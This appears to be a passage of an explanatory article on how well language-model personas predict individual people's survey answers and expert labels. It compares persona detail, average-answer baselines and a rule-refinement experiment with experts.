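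The usual deviation reflects a general tendency, such as giving higher answers than other people to most questions. The deviation on this question reflects a particular preference, such as liking jazz more than most people do. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again. In one dataset, the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, so the researchers could estimate each part.

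| Part of a person's deviation from the average | Share of the variance | How much of it the model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deviation | 6.4% | About a third |
| Lasting deviation on a particular question | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise | 38.8% | None possible |

The lasting deviations on particular questions vary about 8.5 times as much as people's usual deviations. *Noise* similarly claims that most disagreement depends on the combination of judge and case. This pattern helps explain why a general trait such as caution is a poor guide to one person's decisions.

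The exact ratio may not apply to experts, because these were ordinary survey participants answering very different kinds of questions. A surgeon's average willingness to operate on similar patients is probably more meaningful than someone's average deviation across political and personality questions, which may mean little.

Agents can score well on common measures of accuracy even when they fail to predict individuals. A 2024 project led by Joon Sung Park built agents from the self-reports of about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. But if 80% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information about the individuals.

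In all four datasets, guessing the average answer to each question was more accurate than the model's predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison slightly favors the average, because it is based on other people's answers to the same question, which the model hadn't seen. It still shows that a high accuracy score isn't evidence that a persona has captured a person.

The personas did carry some information about individuals. In one dataset, the model's predictions accounted for 4.4% of the variation in how people deviated from the average. When the researchers reassigned the predictions to other participants, that share fell to less than 0.04%.

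### Would richer personas help?

One objection is that most of these personas included too little detail. A role, an industry and the size of an organisation would tell a human actor very little about how to imitate a particular analyst. Ahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same model more information.

| Persona | Variation in people's deviations explained |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10% |
| Demographic details | 2.19% |
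| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |

More detail clearly helped, but even the full record, which included psychological tests and economic preferences, left most of the variation unexplained. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better when given the full record. Noise can't account for the shortfall, because 61% of the variation was stable in the dataset with repeated answers, and the main model explained 5.3%.

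The model also seems not to have used all the useful information in the records. A simple statistical method that used the same records, but also learned from other participants' answers to each question, explained 9.0% in the first dataset and 15.4% in the one with repeated answers. Some of that advantage comes from the extra answers, so we can't tell how much information the model left unused.

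Relevance seems to matter more than length. The model recovered about a quarter of people's lasting question-specific deviations on ten questions about support for particular policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. A long doctoral thesis may contain almost nothing about how its author would label a tutor's remark.

Training a model on human answers can restore variety without making it better at predicting individuals, so measuring variety alone can be misleading. In one dataset, such training raised the typical spread of simulated answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the trained model captured less than half as much of people's question-specific deviations as it had before training.

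The thin-persona objection is therefore partly right, but adding more biography is unlikely to solve the problem. The main experiment by He and colleagues suggests a better approach. They had the two experts label remarks the models disagreed on and explain their reasoning, then used another model to turn the labels and explanations into more precise rules. With these rules, the models matched the experts' consensus on 64.9% of new remarks, compared with 57.8% when they used rules the experts had revised themselves over six months.

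The goal of that experiment was to reproduce what the experts agreed on, so it doesn't show that the same approach would capture how one expert differs from another. Researchers could test this by using the approach to build a persona from one surgeon's decisions about past patients and the reasons for them, then checking whether the persona predicts that surgeon's choices for new patients better than the average choice of other surgeons does.
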